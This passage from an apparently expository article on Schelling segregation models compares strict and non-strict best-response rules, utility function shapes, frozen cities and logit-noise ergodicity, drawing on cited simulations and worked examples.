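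Flat utility is different, and the small ring is misleading here. Five Xs in a row are permanent under the strict rule. Each has at least four like neighbours among her eight, so she never wants to leave, and an O who entered the row would have at most three like neighbours, so none does. A ring that contains four runs of at least five agents, in the order X, O, X, O, can therefore never segregate completely. With ten agents of each type, four such runs fit only if each has exactly five members. A random arrangement of 100 agents of each type has about six runs of five or more on average, and more can form as agents move. The larger ring has about 6 × 10²² equilibria under flat utility, compared with 18 under peaked or spiked utility.

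On large rings, neutral moves matter much more under flat utility than under peaked utility. The members of a long run are content under flat utility, so only neutral moves can break it up. Under peaked utility, most members want a more mixed neighbourhood and leave even under the strict rule.

*An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* proves a result for large rings without neutral moves, although agents there trade places in pairs. An agent with w neighbours on each side is happy, and stays put, if at least half of her neighbourhood is of her own type. A run of w + 1 agents of the same type, called a firewall, never breaks. From a random start on a large ring, the process almost certainly freezes. The average run in the final state is at most on the order of w² agents long, regardless of the ring's size, so a ring ten times as large would have about ten times as many runs.

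The starting state partly determines where these blocks lie. A firewall present at the start remains forever. Others grow from stretches where one type happens to have a clear surplus, because the minority members there are unhappy and tend to swap out. Whether such a stretch becomes a firewall also depends on the order of moves, since unhappy agents just outside it may leave first and shift the balance toward the other type. A stretch of 6w agents produces a firewall of a given type with probability at least of order 1/w, so firewalls of both types form close to almost every agent.

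*Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (2013) extends the swap model to thresholds other than one half and finds that the ring behaves differently in each of five threshold ranges. *Minority population in the one-dimensional Schelling model of segregation* (2015) lets the groups differ in size and finds that, in one version of the model, the recurrent classes are complete segregation and each frozen state by itself.

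### Solid and liquid clusters

Vinković and Kirman (2006), in *A physical analogue of the Schelling model*, compare the two rules to two states of matter. They treat agents as particles whose energy is low when their utility is high. Under the strict rule, a particle moves only if its energy falls, so the system freezes into a solid once no vacancy would lower any particle's energy. Under the non-strict rule, particles also move when their energy stays the same, so the system behaves like a liquid and never stops moving.

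The analogy helps explain why clusters grow in a liquid but not in a solid. An agent deep inside a cluster has only like neighbours, so any dissatisfied agents are at the surface, and a large cluster has less surface for its size than a small one. Small clusters form first because they need only a few agents in the right places. In a liquid, their members can leave even when satisfied, and large clusters gradually absorb them. In a solid, satisfied members never leave, so a small cluster can survive indefinitely beside a large one.

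Vinković and Kirman's simulations, which used stair-like utility on a 100-by-100 grid, fit this description. The grid froze into many small clusters under the strict rule. Small clusters also formed quickly under the non-strict rule, but they merged into one or a few large ones over millions of steps. When agents tolerated at most three unlike neighbours in eight and only 200 cells were empty, the strict rule left many agents in places they disliked because no empty cell suited them.

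The comparison with energy is imperfect because a physical system tends to lower its total energy, while an agent in Schelling's model considers only her own utility. Dall'Asta, Castellano and Marsili (2007), in *Statistical physics of the Schelling model of segregation*, warn that a move which benefits the mover can increase the number of unhappy agents. The analogy therefore describes how clusters grow but doesn't prove that they must, and each version of the model needs its own analysis.

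Dall'Asta and colleagues studied both rules in one dimension with vacancies, where an agent is happy if at most half of her immediate neighbours are unlike her. Under the strict rule, the process always freezes in finite time into blocks of limited length. The number of frozen states grows exponentially with the length of the line. If one group is larger and vacancies are scarce, some of its members remain unhappy in the frozen state because every vacancy would be just as bad for them.

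No frozen states exist under the non-strict rule. An agent at the border between two blocks has one neighbour of each type, so she is content but free to leave for another suitable vacancy. If an agent of the other type then takes her place, the border shifts by one site. Borders wander in this way, and when two meet, the block between them disappears. With few vacancies, the typical block length at first grows like the square root of time.

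But unlike Pancs and Vriend's ring, the line doesn't segregate completely. An agent who leaves a site near a border can deprive another agent of her only like neighbour, and that agent's next move can start a new small cluster. Blocks stop growing once new borders appear as fast as old ones vanish. When vacancies are scarce, the typical block length at that point is inversely proportional to the share of vacant sites. Dall'Asta and colleagues started only from random placements, so their simulations don't directly test whether the long-run pattern is the same from every start. They do show that neutral moves can end the freezing without producing complete segregation.

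Which neutral moves the rule allows also matters. In *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model* (Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal, 2009), satisfied agents on a two-dimensional board could move between satisfactory homes, but dissatisfied agents could not exchange one unsatisfactory home for another. When agents tolerated few unlike neighbours and vacancies were scarce, no vacancy satisfied anyone, so the city stayed close to its starting state.

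Whether people make neutral moves is open to argument. Vinković and Kirman suggest that a household may move for reasons outside the model, provided that the new neighbourhood is no worse. But moving house is expensive, and Pancs and Vriend point out that Schelling's rule, under which satisfied agents stay put, makes sense if moving has a cost too small to outweigh any gain in utility. Even a tiny cost turns a neutral move into a loss, as the small cost of voting does in the committee, so the strict rule is then the better description.

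Even where neutral moves are allowed, the ring theorem depends on how agents move. Pancs and Vriend tested this on a closed strip of 25 cells with ten agents of each type and five vacancies, where an agent could move only into an empty cell. The strip segregated under flat utility and under the peaked function that gives zero utility to agents in a minority, but not under the symmetric one. On the ring, a newcomer can always insert herself at an ideal place and push others along. On the strip, the first agents to move take the ideal vacancies, so later movers must choose among less attractive ones, and their choice depends on whether they would rather be in a majority or a minority.

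## How does the shape of the utility function change what the starting state can fix?

On a board, as on the closed strip, ideal homes can run out. The utility function then determines how households rank the remaining homes, including which ones they rank equally, and therefore which neutral moves exist.

### Seven utility functions

The table lists the utility functions that recur in this literature, where s is again the share of like neighbours. For a household with eight neighbours, s can take nine values, which form 36 pairs. The last column counts the pairs between which the household is indifferent when the threshold θ and m are both one half.

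| Function | Utility | Tied pairs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Stair-like | 1 if s ≥ θ, otherwise 0 | 16 |
| Ramp | s/θ up to s = θ, then 1 | 10 |
| Linear | s | 0 |
| Asymmetrically peaked | 2s up to s = 1/2, then m + 2(1 − m)(1 − s) | 2 |
| Symmetrically peaked | 2s up to s = 1/2, then 2(1 − s) | 4 |
| p50 | 0 below s = 1/2, then m + 2(1 − m)(1 − s) | 6 |
| Spiked | 1 at s = 1/2, otherwise 0 | 28 |

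The symmetric peak is the asymmetric one with m = 0. (A caption in Grauwin and colleagues' working paper misprints the second part of the asymmetric function as m + 2(1 − m)s, which would make utility rise above 1 in a large majority. Their third chapter has the correct formula.)

Pancs and Vriend derive four of the seven utility functions from a single formula. Let x be the percentage of unlike neighbours and c the highest percentage that a household tolerates. Utility is a + d(50 − |x − 50|) for x up to c, with an extra b at exactly x = 50, and zero beyond c. Setting b = d = 0 and c = 50 gives the flat function. A positive d gives p50 when c = 50, and when c = 100 it gives the symmetric peak, which they call p100. The spike has a = d = 0 and a positive b.

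The two best-response rules depend only on the ranking of homes, so doubling every utility or changing a slope without changing the ranking has no effect. The logit rule also depends on the size of the utility differences.

Even changing the threshold may leave the ranking unchanged. With at most eight neighbours and some sites possibly vacant, s can take only 23 values. Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, proves that moving the threshold within the gap between two adjacent values of s doesn't change the final map if the starting map and the random draws stay the same. For example, every threshold above 2/7 and up to 1/3 leaves the same households content.

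### What happens when a tie breaks

Suppose a household is indifferent between two homes, and its utility function then changes so that it prefers the first, while all its other comparisons stay the same. Breaking a tie in this way adds a possible move under the strict rule, because the household previously wouldn't move between the two homes and now will move from the second to the first. It removes a possible move under the non-strict rule, because the household previously could move in either direction and now will move only from the second to the first.

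If the change in the utility function breaks ties but reverses no preference, every move that was an improvement remains one, so the change can remove equilibria but not add any. Some remaining equilibria may become strict, because moves that were neutral are now losses. Before the change, a population could drift out of such an equilibrium under the non-strict rule, but now it is stuck there.

Flat utility and p50 both rank every minority position below every other position, but p50 also ranks the other positions by how mixed they are. On Pancs and Vriend's board of 25 cells, switching from flat utility to p50 reduces the number of equilibria from 430,110 to 2,880. When the opposite edges of the board are joined, the same switch reduces the number from 463,730, none of which are strict, to 210, of which ten are strict.

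The moves that open up under the strict rule don't always lead to a resting point. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor, 2018) studies households with ramp utility on networks. In one version, two households trade places if both gain. With a threshold of at most one half, both must have more unlike than like neighbours before the trade. Each then moves to a home where its own group is in the majority, so every trade lowers the number of neighbouring pairs from opposite groups, and trading must eventually stop.

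Chauhan and colleagues then give each household a favourite location, which breaks ties between homes that are otherwise equally good, such as two satisfactory ones. Improving moves can now cycle when households jump to vacancies instead of trading places, at any threshold above 1/3 and up to 2/3. In *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025), where utility is the number of different groups among a household's neighbours, improving jumps can also cycle, but improving trades cannot on any network. Such cycles rule out a potential function, though a different order of moves may still lead to an equilibrium.

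Under the non-strict rule, a single tie can determine whether segregation breaks down easily. In a city with a red half and a green half, a red household deep in the red half has only like neighbours, and in a vacancy deep in the green half it would have none. With the symmetric peak, both homes are worth 0, so the household is indifferent and moves half the time. The next red household to consider a vacancy beside the first would have one like neighbour in eight, which raises its utility from 0 to 0.25. Red households can therefore gather in the green half.

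If m is 0.5, the first household would lose 0.5 by moving and the second would lose 0.25, so neither best-response rule allows either move. A household from the red interior would break even by moving to a vacancy among greens if it had two red neighbours there, and would gain only if it had at least three. Such vacancies exist only near the border, where a home in the first green row has three red neighbours and is worth 0.75. The border can therefore become ragged, but nobody has a reason to settle alone in the other half.

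### Random and segregated starts under the three rules

Simulations can show how much of the starting map survives in practice. Grauwin and colleagues used a 30-by-30 grid of homes, with 405 households in each group, 90 vacancies and eight neighbours per home. They measured segregation by the average share of like neighbours, rescaled so that a random city scores 0 and a city where nobody has an unlike neighbour scores 1. For example, an average share of 80% scores 0.6.

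A best-response run ended when the city froze or when each household had received 1,000 chances to move on average. Since each chance involved one vacancy out of 90, a household received about eleven offers per vacancy. The comparison of the random and segregated starts came out as follows:

| Utility | Strict best response | Non-strict best response | Logit, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair-like | Depends on the start | Generally does not | Does not |
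| Asymmetrically peaked | Depends on the start | Depends on the start | Does not |

With stair-like utility, content households keep moving among the homes at or above the threshold. Gauvin and colleagues liken these moves to thermal noise, although no household ever accepts a loss of utility. In Grauwin and colleagues' city, allowing neutral moves increased segregation at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it also increased average utility, because the moves led to arrangements in which households had far more like neighbours than they required. Under the strict rule, households stopped moving before reaching those arrangements.

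With the asymmetric peak, few ties remain. A household that has the ideal mix moves only to another home with the same mix, and a household in the interior of its own group's territory won't move into the other group's. Segregation rose gradually with m under both best-response rules, but under the logit rule it jumped as m went from 0.35 to 0.5.

Grauwin and colleagues stopped each pair of logit runs only once the random and segregated starts gave similar averages. The runs therefore don't show how long the starting state affects the city, although the logit rule guarantees that the effect eventually disappears.

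In the non-strict case, a gap between runs from the two starts after 1,000 chances per household could mean that the city has several recurrent classes, or only that it is moving slowly toward a single one. Averages aren't enough to tell which is true, and they can match even when the maps differ.

### Every equilibrium on a board of 25 cells

Pancs and Vriend could list all the equilibria of their small board, which helps with the first of these problems. They also ran each combination of rule and utility function 1,000 times from random starts, for 100,000 turns per run. A cluster here is a connected group of one type, and a random placement has 7.8 clusters on average.

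| | Flat | p50 | p100 (symmetric peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | 430,110 | 2,880 | 387,954 |
| Strict equilibria | 0 | 0 | 36,482 |
| Non-strict rule: runs in an equilibrium at the end | 404 | 370 | 999 |
| Non-strict rule: runs in a strict equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 854 |
| Non-strict rule: average clusters at the end | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Strict rule: runs in an equilibrium at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 997 |
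| Strict rule: runs in a strict equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 442 |
| Strict rule: average clusters at the end | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

With the symmetric peak, each of the 36,482 strict equilibria is its own recurrent class under the non-strict rule, so dependence on the starting state is permanent. In the simulations, 854 of 1,000 random starts led to one of these equilibria.

That figure is partly due to the length of the runs. Pancs and Vriend calculate that if each of the 100,000 turns had been a fresh random placement, and the search had stopped at the first strict equilibrium, 524 of 1,000 runs would have found one. Best response finds strict equilibria more often than random search, but not overwhelmingly more often.

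Flat utility and p50 have no strict equilibria on this board. They could still have more than one recurrent class, as the example of the drivers with headlights showed, but the simulations suggest a single kind of outcome. After 100,000 turns under the non-strict rule, 91% of the runs with flat utility and 98% of those with p50 were completely segregated. On the board with joined edges, where p50 has ten strict equilibria, four runs in 1,000 ended in one of them.

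Equilibria are more segregated when households prefer an even mix (p50) than under flat utility, where they have no such preference. Under p50, 64% of equilibria are completely segregated, and the average number of clusters is 3.6, compared with 4.3 under flat utility. A household surrounded by its own group will move to a vacancy with an even mix under p50, but has no reason to under flat utility. A map with both such a household and such a vacancy can therefore be an equilibrium under flat utility but not under p50. The maps that remain equilibria under p50 tend to have few evenly mixed vacancies.

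The functions also lead to very different cities on a board of 100 by 100 cells. Pancs and Vriend ran each of the three once under the non-strict rule, for 50 million turns. Every run started from the same random placement of 8,000 households, which formed just over 2,000 clusters. Flat utility reduced the number of clusters to between two and six most of the time, and p50 reduced it to about twelve, with more crooked borders. With the symmetric peak, about 1,700 clusters remained, and the final map looked much like a random one. Because the starting state was the same, the runs show the effect of the utility function but not whether a segregated start would have led to a different outcome.

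### Why the strict rule looked harmless on the small board

Pancs and Vriend concluded that inertia, their name for the strict rule, is not essential to Schelling's result. The table supports this conclusion, since the average number of clusters hardly differs between the rules. Grauwin and colleagues nevertheless found that, under the strict rule, the final city depends strongly on the initial one.

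Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the two questions. Pancs and Vriend asked whether cities that start at random become equally segregated under both rules, while Grauwin and colleagues asked whether cities that start at random end up like cities that start segregated. Runs from random starts alone can't answer the second question, however many there are.

In Pancs and Vriend's count, the flat-utility equilibria have 4.3 clusters on average, but the strict-rule runs from random starts ended with 2.4. Random starts thus tend to lead to the more segregated equilibria, and only cities that start in or near the many less segregated ones settle there. With inertia, all 1,000 flat-utility runs ended in equilibrium, compared with 404 without it.

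The size of the board matters too. A board of 25 cells with ten households per group has little room for several separate clusters large enough to keep their members content. On a large board, many such clusters can form far apart and then freeze.

Singh, Vainchtein and Weiss (2007), in *Schelling's Segregation Model*, measured this effect with stair-like utility. A household was happy if at least three of the eight surrounding homes held members of its own group. Under a strict rule, only unhappy households moved, and only to homes where they would be happy. With a third of the homes vacant, an 8 by 8 board ended with one or two large areas per group, while a 100 by 100 board ended with many clusters and no citywide segregation. Results for 200 by 200 boards were similar to those for 100 by 100, so the difference is between very small cities and all others.

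The starting map explains part of this. Singh and colleagues began with a checkerboard, removed some households at random and rearranged two small blocks. On a full checkerboard each household has four like neighbours, all diagonal, and needs only three, so it can lose one and still be happy. Households move only where several neighbours are missing or a block has been disturbed. Large pieces of the checkerboard therefore survive to the end, and more of it survives when there are fewer vacancies.

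When households needed four like neighbours, those in the checkerboard had none to spare. The checkerboard broke up into compact clusters, which stretched across the whole city when only 2% of homes were vacant. When households needed five, moves in a city with few vacancies soon stopped, leaving most people unhappy, because a vacancy in an intact checkerboard has only four neighbours from each group. Large clusters formed once Singh and colleagues let unhappy households from opposite groups trade places whenever no vacancy would satisfy them.

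Random starting maps produced final cities with similar statistics to those that began as checkerboards, except when vacancies were scarce. Two well-mixed starts can therefore lead to similar levels of segregation even under the strict rule, as long as there are enough vacancies. Grauwin and colleagues' comparison was a harder test because their second start was already segregated.

### Frozen cities

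Households in a city can stop moving because too many are content or because the discontented ones can't find a better vacancy. The second cause depends on the shape of the utility function below the threshold. With stair-like utility, if no vacancy reaches the threshold, nobody moves under the strict rule and the starting map never changes.

*The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 versions of the Schelling model. Each city had about 10,000 homes, and a household's neighbourhood was the roughly 316 homes within a distance of ten. When discontented households moved only to satisfactory homes, cities that started with a random arrangement segregated at moderate satisfaction thresholds. When the threshold exceeded an upper critical value, between 0.5 and 0.8 depending on the version and the vacancy rate, the cities stayed almost as they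 had begun.

Large neighbourhoods make this worse because random placement gives them a mix close to that of the whole city. If half the homes are vacant, a neighbourhood of 316 homes contains about 158 households. When the groups are equally large, the chance that at least three quarters of these households belong to a given group is less than one in a billion. With eight neighbours, the chance is about 14%. A threshold of 0.75 can therefore leave a city frozen in a model with large neighbourhoods, even though many homes would meet it at the start in a model with small ones.

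Boke and colleagues tested the explanation by letting any number of households share a home. One satisfactory home is then enough to start the process, because many households can move into it and make nearby homes satisfactory too. With this change, the point at which cities froze almost exactly matched the point at which the expected number of satisfactory homes in a random city falls below one.

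Cities also segregated at high thresholds when Boke and colleagues replaced the step utility function with one that slopes upward below the threshold, and let households take any home that raised their utility. A household that wanted 80% like neighbours and had 50% would now accept 55%. Its arrival made the new neighbourhood slightly more attractive to others of its group, and small chance differences in the starting map grew until households reached their thresholds. The slope breaks ties between homes below the threshold, so discontented households can make moves that the strict rule blocks under a step function.

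How far households search also affects how much of the starting map survives. When households took the nearest suitable vacancy, as in Schelling's original rule, the final city stayed closer to its initial arrangement and had long, finger-like clusters. When they searched the whole city at random, the clusters were more compact. Boke and colleagues used only random starts, and in the 2026 revision of their paper they name the effect of other utility functions as the next question to study.

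Unlike a slope below the threshold, a slope above it removes the neutral moves of content households. For this reason, Benenson and Hatna (2009), in *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics*, argue that households should be "satisficers", who treat all sufficiently friendly neighbourhoods as equal, rather than maximisers, who always want more like neighbours. Their utility function is a ramp, so discontented households prefer friendlier neighbourhoods and content ones remain mobile. They also give every household a 1% chance per round of looking for a new home for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. The household then accepts any home that is no worse, so these extra moves are neutral too.

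Mobility alone doesn't produce segregation. In another of Boke and colleagues' versions, discontented households moved to any vacancy, satisfactory or not. At high thresholds almost everyone was discontented and kept moving, and the few who found a satisfactory home soon became discontented again as their neighbours changed. The detailed layout no longer resembled the starting map, but the city remained as mixed as before. Households in *Relocation without preference* (2026) also have no preference among destinations, but there even the overall pattern can depend on the starting state. In a simple case with at most two households per neighbourhood, many distributions without mixed neighbourhoods are possible equilibria, and the initial distribution helps determine which one the city approaches.

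Stair-like utility can also preserve the effect of the starting state when content households are free to move. *Jamming and pattern formation in models of segregation* (Rogers and McKane, 2012) models a city as a very large number of districts with nine homes each. A household offered a random vacancy takes it if fewer than three members of the other group live in that district. When less than about 8% of homes are vacant, the city has a mixed and a segregated stable state, and the same households following the same rule stay in whichever of the two they start in. Above about 8%, only the segregated state is stable.

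As in Gauvin and colleagues' model, a discontented household can't move from one unsatisfactory home to another, so the rule allows fewer moves than the full non-strict rule. Grauwin and colleagues allowed such moves in their model city, where 10% of homes were vacant and the final state generally didn't depend on the starting state under stair-like utility. The critical vacancy rate also depends on the geometry, and Rogers and McKane found a different value when they simulated a grid instead of districts.

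Just above the critical rate, a city that starts mixed changes little for a long time and then segregates quickly. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square root of the distance from the critical rate, so it about doubles when that distance is cut to a quarter. In simulations with 1,000 districts and 8% vacancies, chance determined when the city segregated, and some runs ended with the city still mixed.

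## Why does logit noise make the long run independent of the starting state?

Players who follow the logit rule sometimes choose an action that lowers their payoff, so they can leave any equilibrium, strict or not. If the game has finitely many states and the noise level T stays above zero, this erases the influence of the starting state in the long run. The proof uses the irreducibility and aperiodicity of the process.

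### The ergodicity argument

A process is irreducible if it can get from any state to any other. The logit probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)) is positive however large the loss, so every sequence of single moves has positive probability. In a city with one vacancy, for example, a red and a green household can exchange homes in three moves. The red household moves to the vacancy, the green household moves into the red one's old home, and the red household then moves into the green one's old home. Moves like these can turn any map into any other, so the process is irreducible.

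The proof only requires each move to have a probability above zero, and that probability can be tiny. In the city that Grauwin and colleagues simulated, with 810 households and 90 vacancies, the chance of drawing a particular household and a particular vacancy is 1 in 72,900. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so at T = 0.1 a household accepts even the worst possible loss about once in 22,000 offers. Any given move therefore has a chance of at least 1 in 1.6 billion at each step.

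A process is aperiodic if its returns to a state aren't restricted to multiples of some number of steps greater than one. If the driver whose turn it is in the road game always switched sides, the process would still be irreducible, but drivers who began at LL would match after every even number of steps and mismatch after every odd number. Knowing the starting state would therefore rule out half the states at any time. Under the logit rule, the driver may also stay put, so the process can return to a state after an odd or even number of steps and is aperiodic.

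*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) explains that a finite process with both properties can be in any state after some fixed number of steps r, wherever it began. Let δ be the smallest probability of going from any one state to any other, or back to itself, in r steps, and run two independent copies of the process from different starting states. Wherever the second copy is after r steps, the first is in the same state with probability at least δ. If they haven't met, they again have at least a δ chance of meeting over the next r steps, so the probability that they still haven't met after n such rounds is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Once they meet, the probabilities of their future states are the same, regardless of where they began. Every starting state therefore leads to the same long-run distribution over states, called the stationary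 distribution.

The argument doesn't require a potential function or even an equilibrium. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) shows that in matching pennies, where best responses cycle, each of the four states has a long-run probability of one quarter at every noise level.

### An example with three states

Take the road game at T ≈ 0.455, where a driver accepts a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and a gain of 1 with probability 0.9. Treating LR and RL as a single state, "mismatch", gives these probabilities for the next step:

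| From | To LL | To mismatch | To RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mismatch | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| RR | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The stationary distribution is 45% LL, 10% mismatch and 45% RR. If the three states have these probabilities now, they have them again after the next step. For LL, for example, 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45. The chance of finding the drivers at LL approaches 45% from either equilibrium:

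| Steps taken | Chance of LL after starting at LL | Chance of LL after starting at RR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 27.6% |
| 25 | 48.6% | 41.4% |
| 50 | 45.3% | 44.7% |

After t steps, the gap between the two columns is 0.9ᵗ, which is the probability that neither driver has switched yet. Once they mismatch, they are equally likely to go on to LL or RR, so the starting state no longer affects where they go.

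The noise also must not fade too quickly. If the drivers' error probability is 1/2 at the first step, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t steps is 1/(t + 1), which still goes to zero. If the error probabilities fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below one half, so the starting state always matters. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, likewise notes that his earlier results for noisy play still hold if the noise fades slowly enough, but not if it fades quickly.

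### What a single run does

If 1,000 separate pairs of drivers play this game, then in the long run about 450 pairs are at LL at any moment, 450 are at RR and 100 are mismatched, whether all of them began at LL or all at RR. But a pair that reaches LL or RR stays there for ten steps on average before someone switches. In Page's terms, equilibrium dependence has gone but state dependence remains. We can predict a pair's next state well from its current one, but its state a thousand steps ago is almost no help.

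The stationary distribution also describes a single run over time. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls this the time average property. Over a long enough run, one pair spends about 45% of its time at LL, wherever it started. It keeps moving between the two equilibria rather than settling into a compromise. With less noise, it stays at each one longer, and *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) studies games in which the process keeps to one pattern for a long time before jumping to another.

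The difference between the distribution and a single run is larger in a city. Grauwin and colleagues' grid has no edges, so all homes are in equivalent positions. In the long run, each home therefore has a 45% chance of housing a red household, a 45% chance of housing a green one and a 10% chance of being vacant, regardless of the initial map. These odds hold even if the city is sharply segregated at every moment, because the red and green areas can be anywhere. The long-run level of segregation is predictable, but finding out which streets are red today still requires a recent map.

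### Where the logit formula comes from

The logit formula follows from a model in which people always choose what they like best, but the modeller doesn't observe everything they care about. Grauwin and colleagues derive it this way, following the economist Daniel McFadden. Suppose that a household's full utility from home i is uᵢ + Tεᵢ, where uᵢ depends on the neighbours and εᵢ, the shock, stands for everything else. The household moves from home 1 to home 2 if

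u₂ + Tε₂ > u₁ + Tε₁.

The shocks are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, under which a draw is below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Statisticians use this distribution to model the largest of many random quantities. If ε is a shock, e^(−ε) exceeds any positive number y with probability e⁻ʸ, so it has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average.

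Dividing the condition by T, reversing the signs and taking exponentials gives

e^(−ε₂) · e^(−u₂/T) < e^(−ε₁) · e^(−u₁/T).

Each side is now a waiting time, for an event that happens at rate e^(u₂/T) on the left and e^(u₁/T) on the right. The household moves if the event for home 2 happens first, and the probability of this is that event's share of the total rate:

e^(u₂/T) / (e^(u₁/T) + e^(u₂/T)) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d = u₂ − u₁.

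The noise level T therefore measures how much the unobserved motives matter. The difference between the two shock terms has a standard deviation of about 1.8T. At T = 0.1 this is 0.18, while the neighbourhood can change utility by at most 1.

The ergodicity argument also applies with more than two options, both in the model of Auletta and colleagues and in that of Grauwin and colleagues. In Auletta and colleagues' model, a player compares all her actions at once and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(u/T). As T goes to 0, this rule approaches a best response with random tie-breaking, while Grauwin and colleagues' rule approaches the better-response rule.

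Economists and psychologists used random choice of this kind long before game theorists did. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Ferraioli, in *Logit Dynamics*, credits Lawrence Blume with bringing the rule into game dynamics in 1993. Blume's players live on a lattice and play only against their neighbours. They revise their actions at random, independent times, so two players never move at once. The log-odds of choosing one action over another are proportional to the difference in payoff. Physicists already used the Gibbs distribution to describe how often a system at a given temperature is in each of its states. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit Blume with recognising that this distribution has a logit interpretation. The noise level corresponds to the temperature.

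The derivation gives the logit rule at every step only if a household draws new shocks each time it considers a move. This assumption fits shocks from passing moods and incomplete information better than shocks from something like a short commute, which lasts for years. If each household's shock for each home stayed fixed, households would follow an ordinary best-response rule with a more detailed utility function. The city could then stop changing, and its final state could depend on its starting state.

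### How the process differs from quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, often uses the same logit formula, but it is static, so it has no starting state. In the logit version, each player chooses with logit probabilities based on how likely the others are to choose each action, and everyone's beliefs about those likelihoods are correct. The equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the formula returns unchanged when players respond to it.

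In the road game, suppose that each driver keeps left with probability p. Keeping left then pays p on average and keeping right pays 1 − p, so a quantal response equilibrium must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/T)).

At T ≈ 0.455, this equation has three solutions: 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The logit process at the same noise level has only one stationary distribution, and it differs from all three:

| | LL | Mismatch | RR |
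|---|---|---|---|
| Logit process in the long run | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, p = 3/4 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, p = 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, p = 1/4 | 6% | 38% | 56% |

The drivers match more often in the process because each responds to the side the other is actually using. In a quantal response equilibrium, each driver knows only the other's probabilities, and their choices are independent. Having three solutions also brings back the problem that noise removed from the process, since something outside the equation must determine which one applies. (The terms invite confusion, because Ferraioli calls the stationary distribution of the logit process a "logit equilibrium", a name that economists also use for the logit form of quantal response equilibrium.)

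The two ideas are related in large populations. *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* (Blume and Durlauf, 2003) studies players who choose between two actions and want to match the population average. Over any fixed stretch of time, the average choice in a large enough population closely follows a differential equation, whose fixed points are the states where the average stops changing. When there are three fixed points, the middle one is unstable and the outer two are stable.

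If many drivers meet at random at the noise level used above, a population that starts with 60% keeping left therefore moves toward 75%, and one that starts with 40% moves toward 25%. The starting state matters even though the noise never stops. A finite population will eventually move from near one of these states to near the other, but the larger it is, the longer the differential equation approximates its behavior well.

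### Why tiny noise differs from no noise

In the road game, the long run at a tiny T does not resemble the long run at T = 0, even though the logit rule approaches the non-strict best-response rule move by move as T goes to 0.

Let e = 1/(1 + exp(1/T)) be the probability that a driver accepts a loss of 1. After t steps, the gap between the two starts in the chance of finding the drivers at LL is (1 − e)ᵗ:

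| Noise level T | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row with positive noise, the gap eventually falls to 0, while in every column it rises to 1 as the noise T shrinks. The result therefore depends on which limit we take first. The starting state has no effect if time goes to infinity and then T goes to 0, but if T goes to 0 first, the starting state fixes the equilibrium however long we then wait.

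Without noise, a game with two or more strict equilibria has many stationary distributions. In the road game, any split of probability between LL and RR is stationary, because neither state ever changes. With noise there is only one stationary distribution, and Blume proves that it approaches one of the noiseless ones as the noise vanishes. In the road game, the limit is an even split between LL and RR, because the two sides of the road are interchangeable. When one equilibrium has a higher potential than the other, the limit can put all its weight on that equilibrium, even if the population started at the other.

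The long run changes abruptly at T = 0 only if the non-strict rule has more than one recurrent class. The committee whose members could vote at no cost has just one, the four states in which the motion passes, so neutral moves alone make its long run independent of the starting state. Under the non-strict rule, the committee spends a quarter of its time in each of these states in the long run, and the logit rule's stationary distribution approaches the same probabilities as T goes to 0.

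### Is the independence only a convenience?

A sceptic could say that modellers add noise because it gives them a single answer. Grauwin and colleagues call the long run's independence of the starting state "highly convenient", and Blume and Durlauf show that it can coexist with strong dependence over any period one might observe. Sandholm argues that such a model is only a technical device for producing unique predictions unless the change it predicts happens soon enough to matter to the people concerned. In one of his examples, which uses a different kind of noise, the change would take a population of 200 about 200 billion years, even at one round per second.

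The usual reply is that the noise is real, because people act on motives that the utility function leaves out, whereas best response assumes that they never do. Grauwin and colleagues therefore regard the logit rule as both more realistic and more convenient than best response. Blume lists experimentation and changing preferences as further reasons for random choice, but considers bounded rationality the most important.

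The reply is a good argument for some noise, but ergodicity doesn't follow from the fact that people often make small sacrifices for unmodelled reasons. Blume points out in *How noise matters* (2003) that models which leave the sources of noise unexplained can succeed only if their results don't depend much on its nature. Independence from the starting state does depend on one feature of the noise, which is that players sometimes accept even the loss that deters them from leaving an equilibrium. Extreme-value shocks have no upper limit, so this always happens eventually under the logit rule. But if a driver's unmodelled motives could never outweigh the loss of 1 from using the wrong side of the road, LL and RR would remain absorbing, however unpredictable the driver was when less was at stake.

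## Which outcome does logit noise select?

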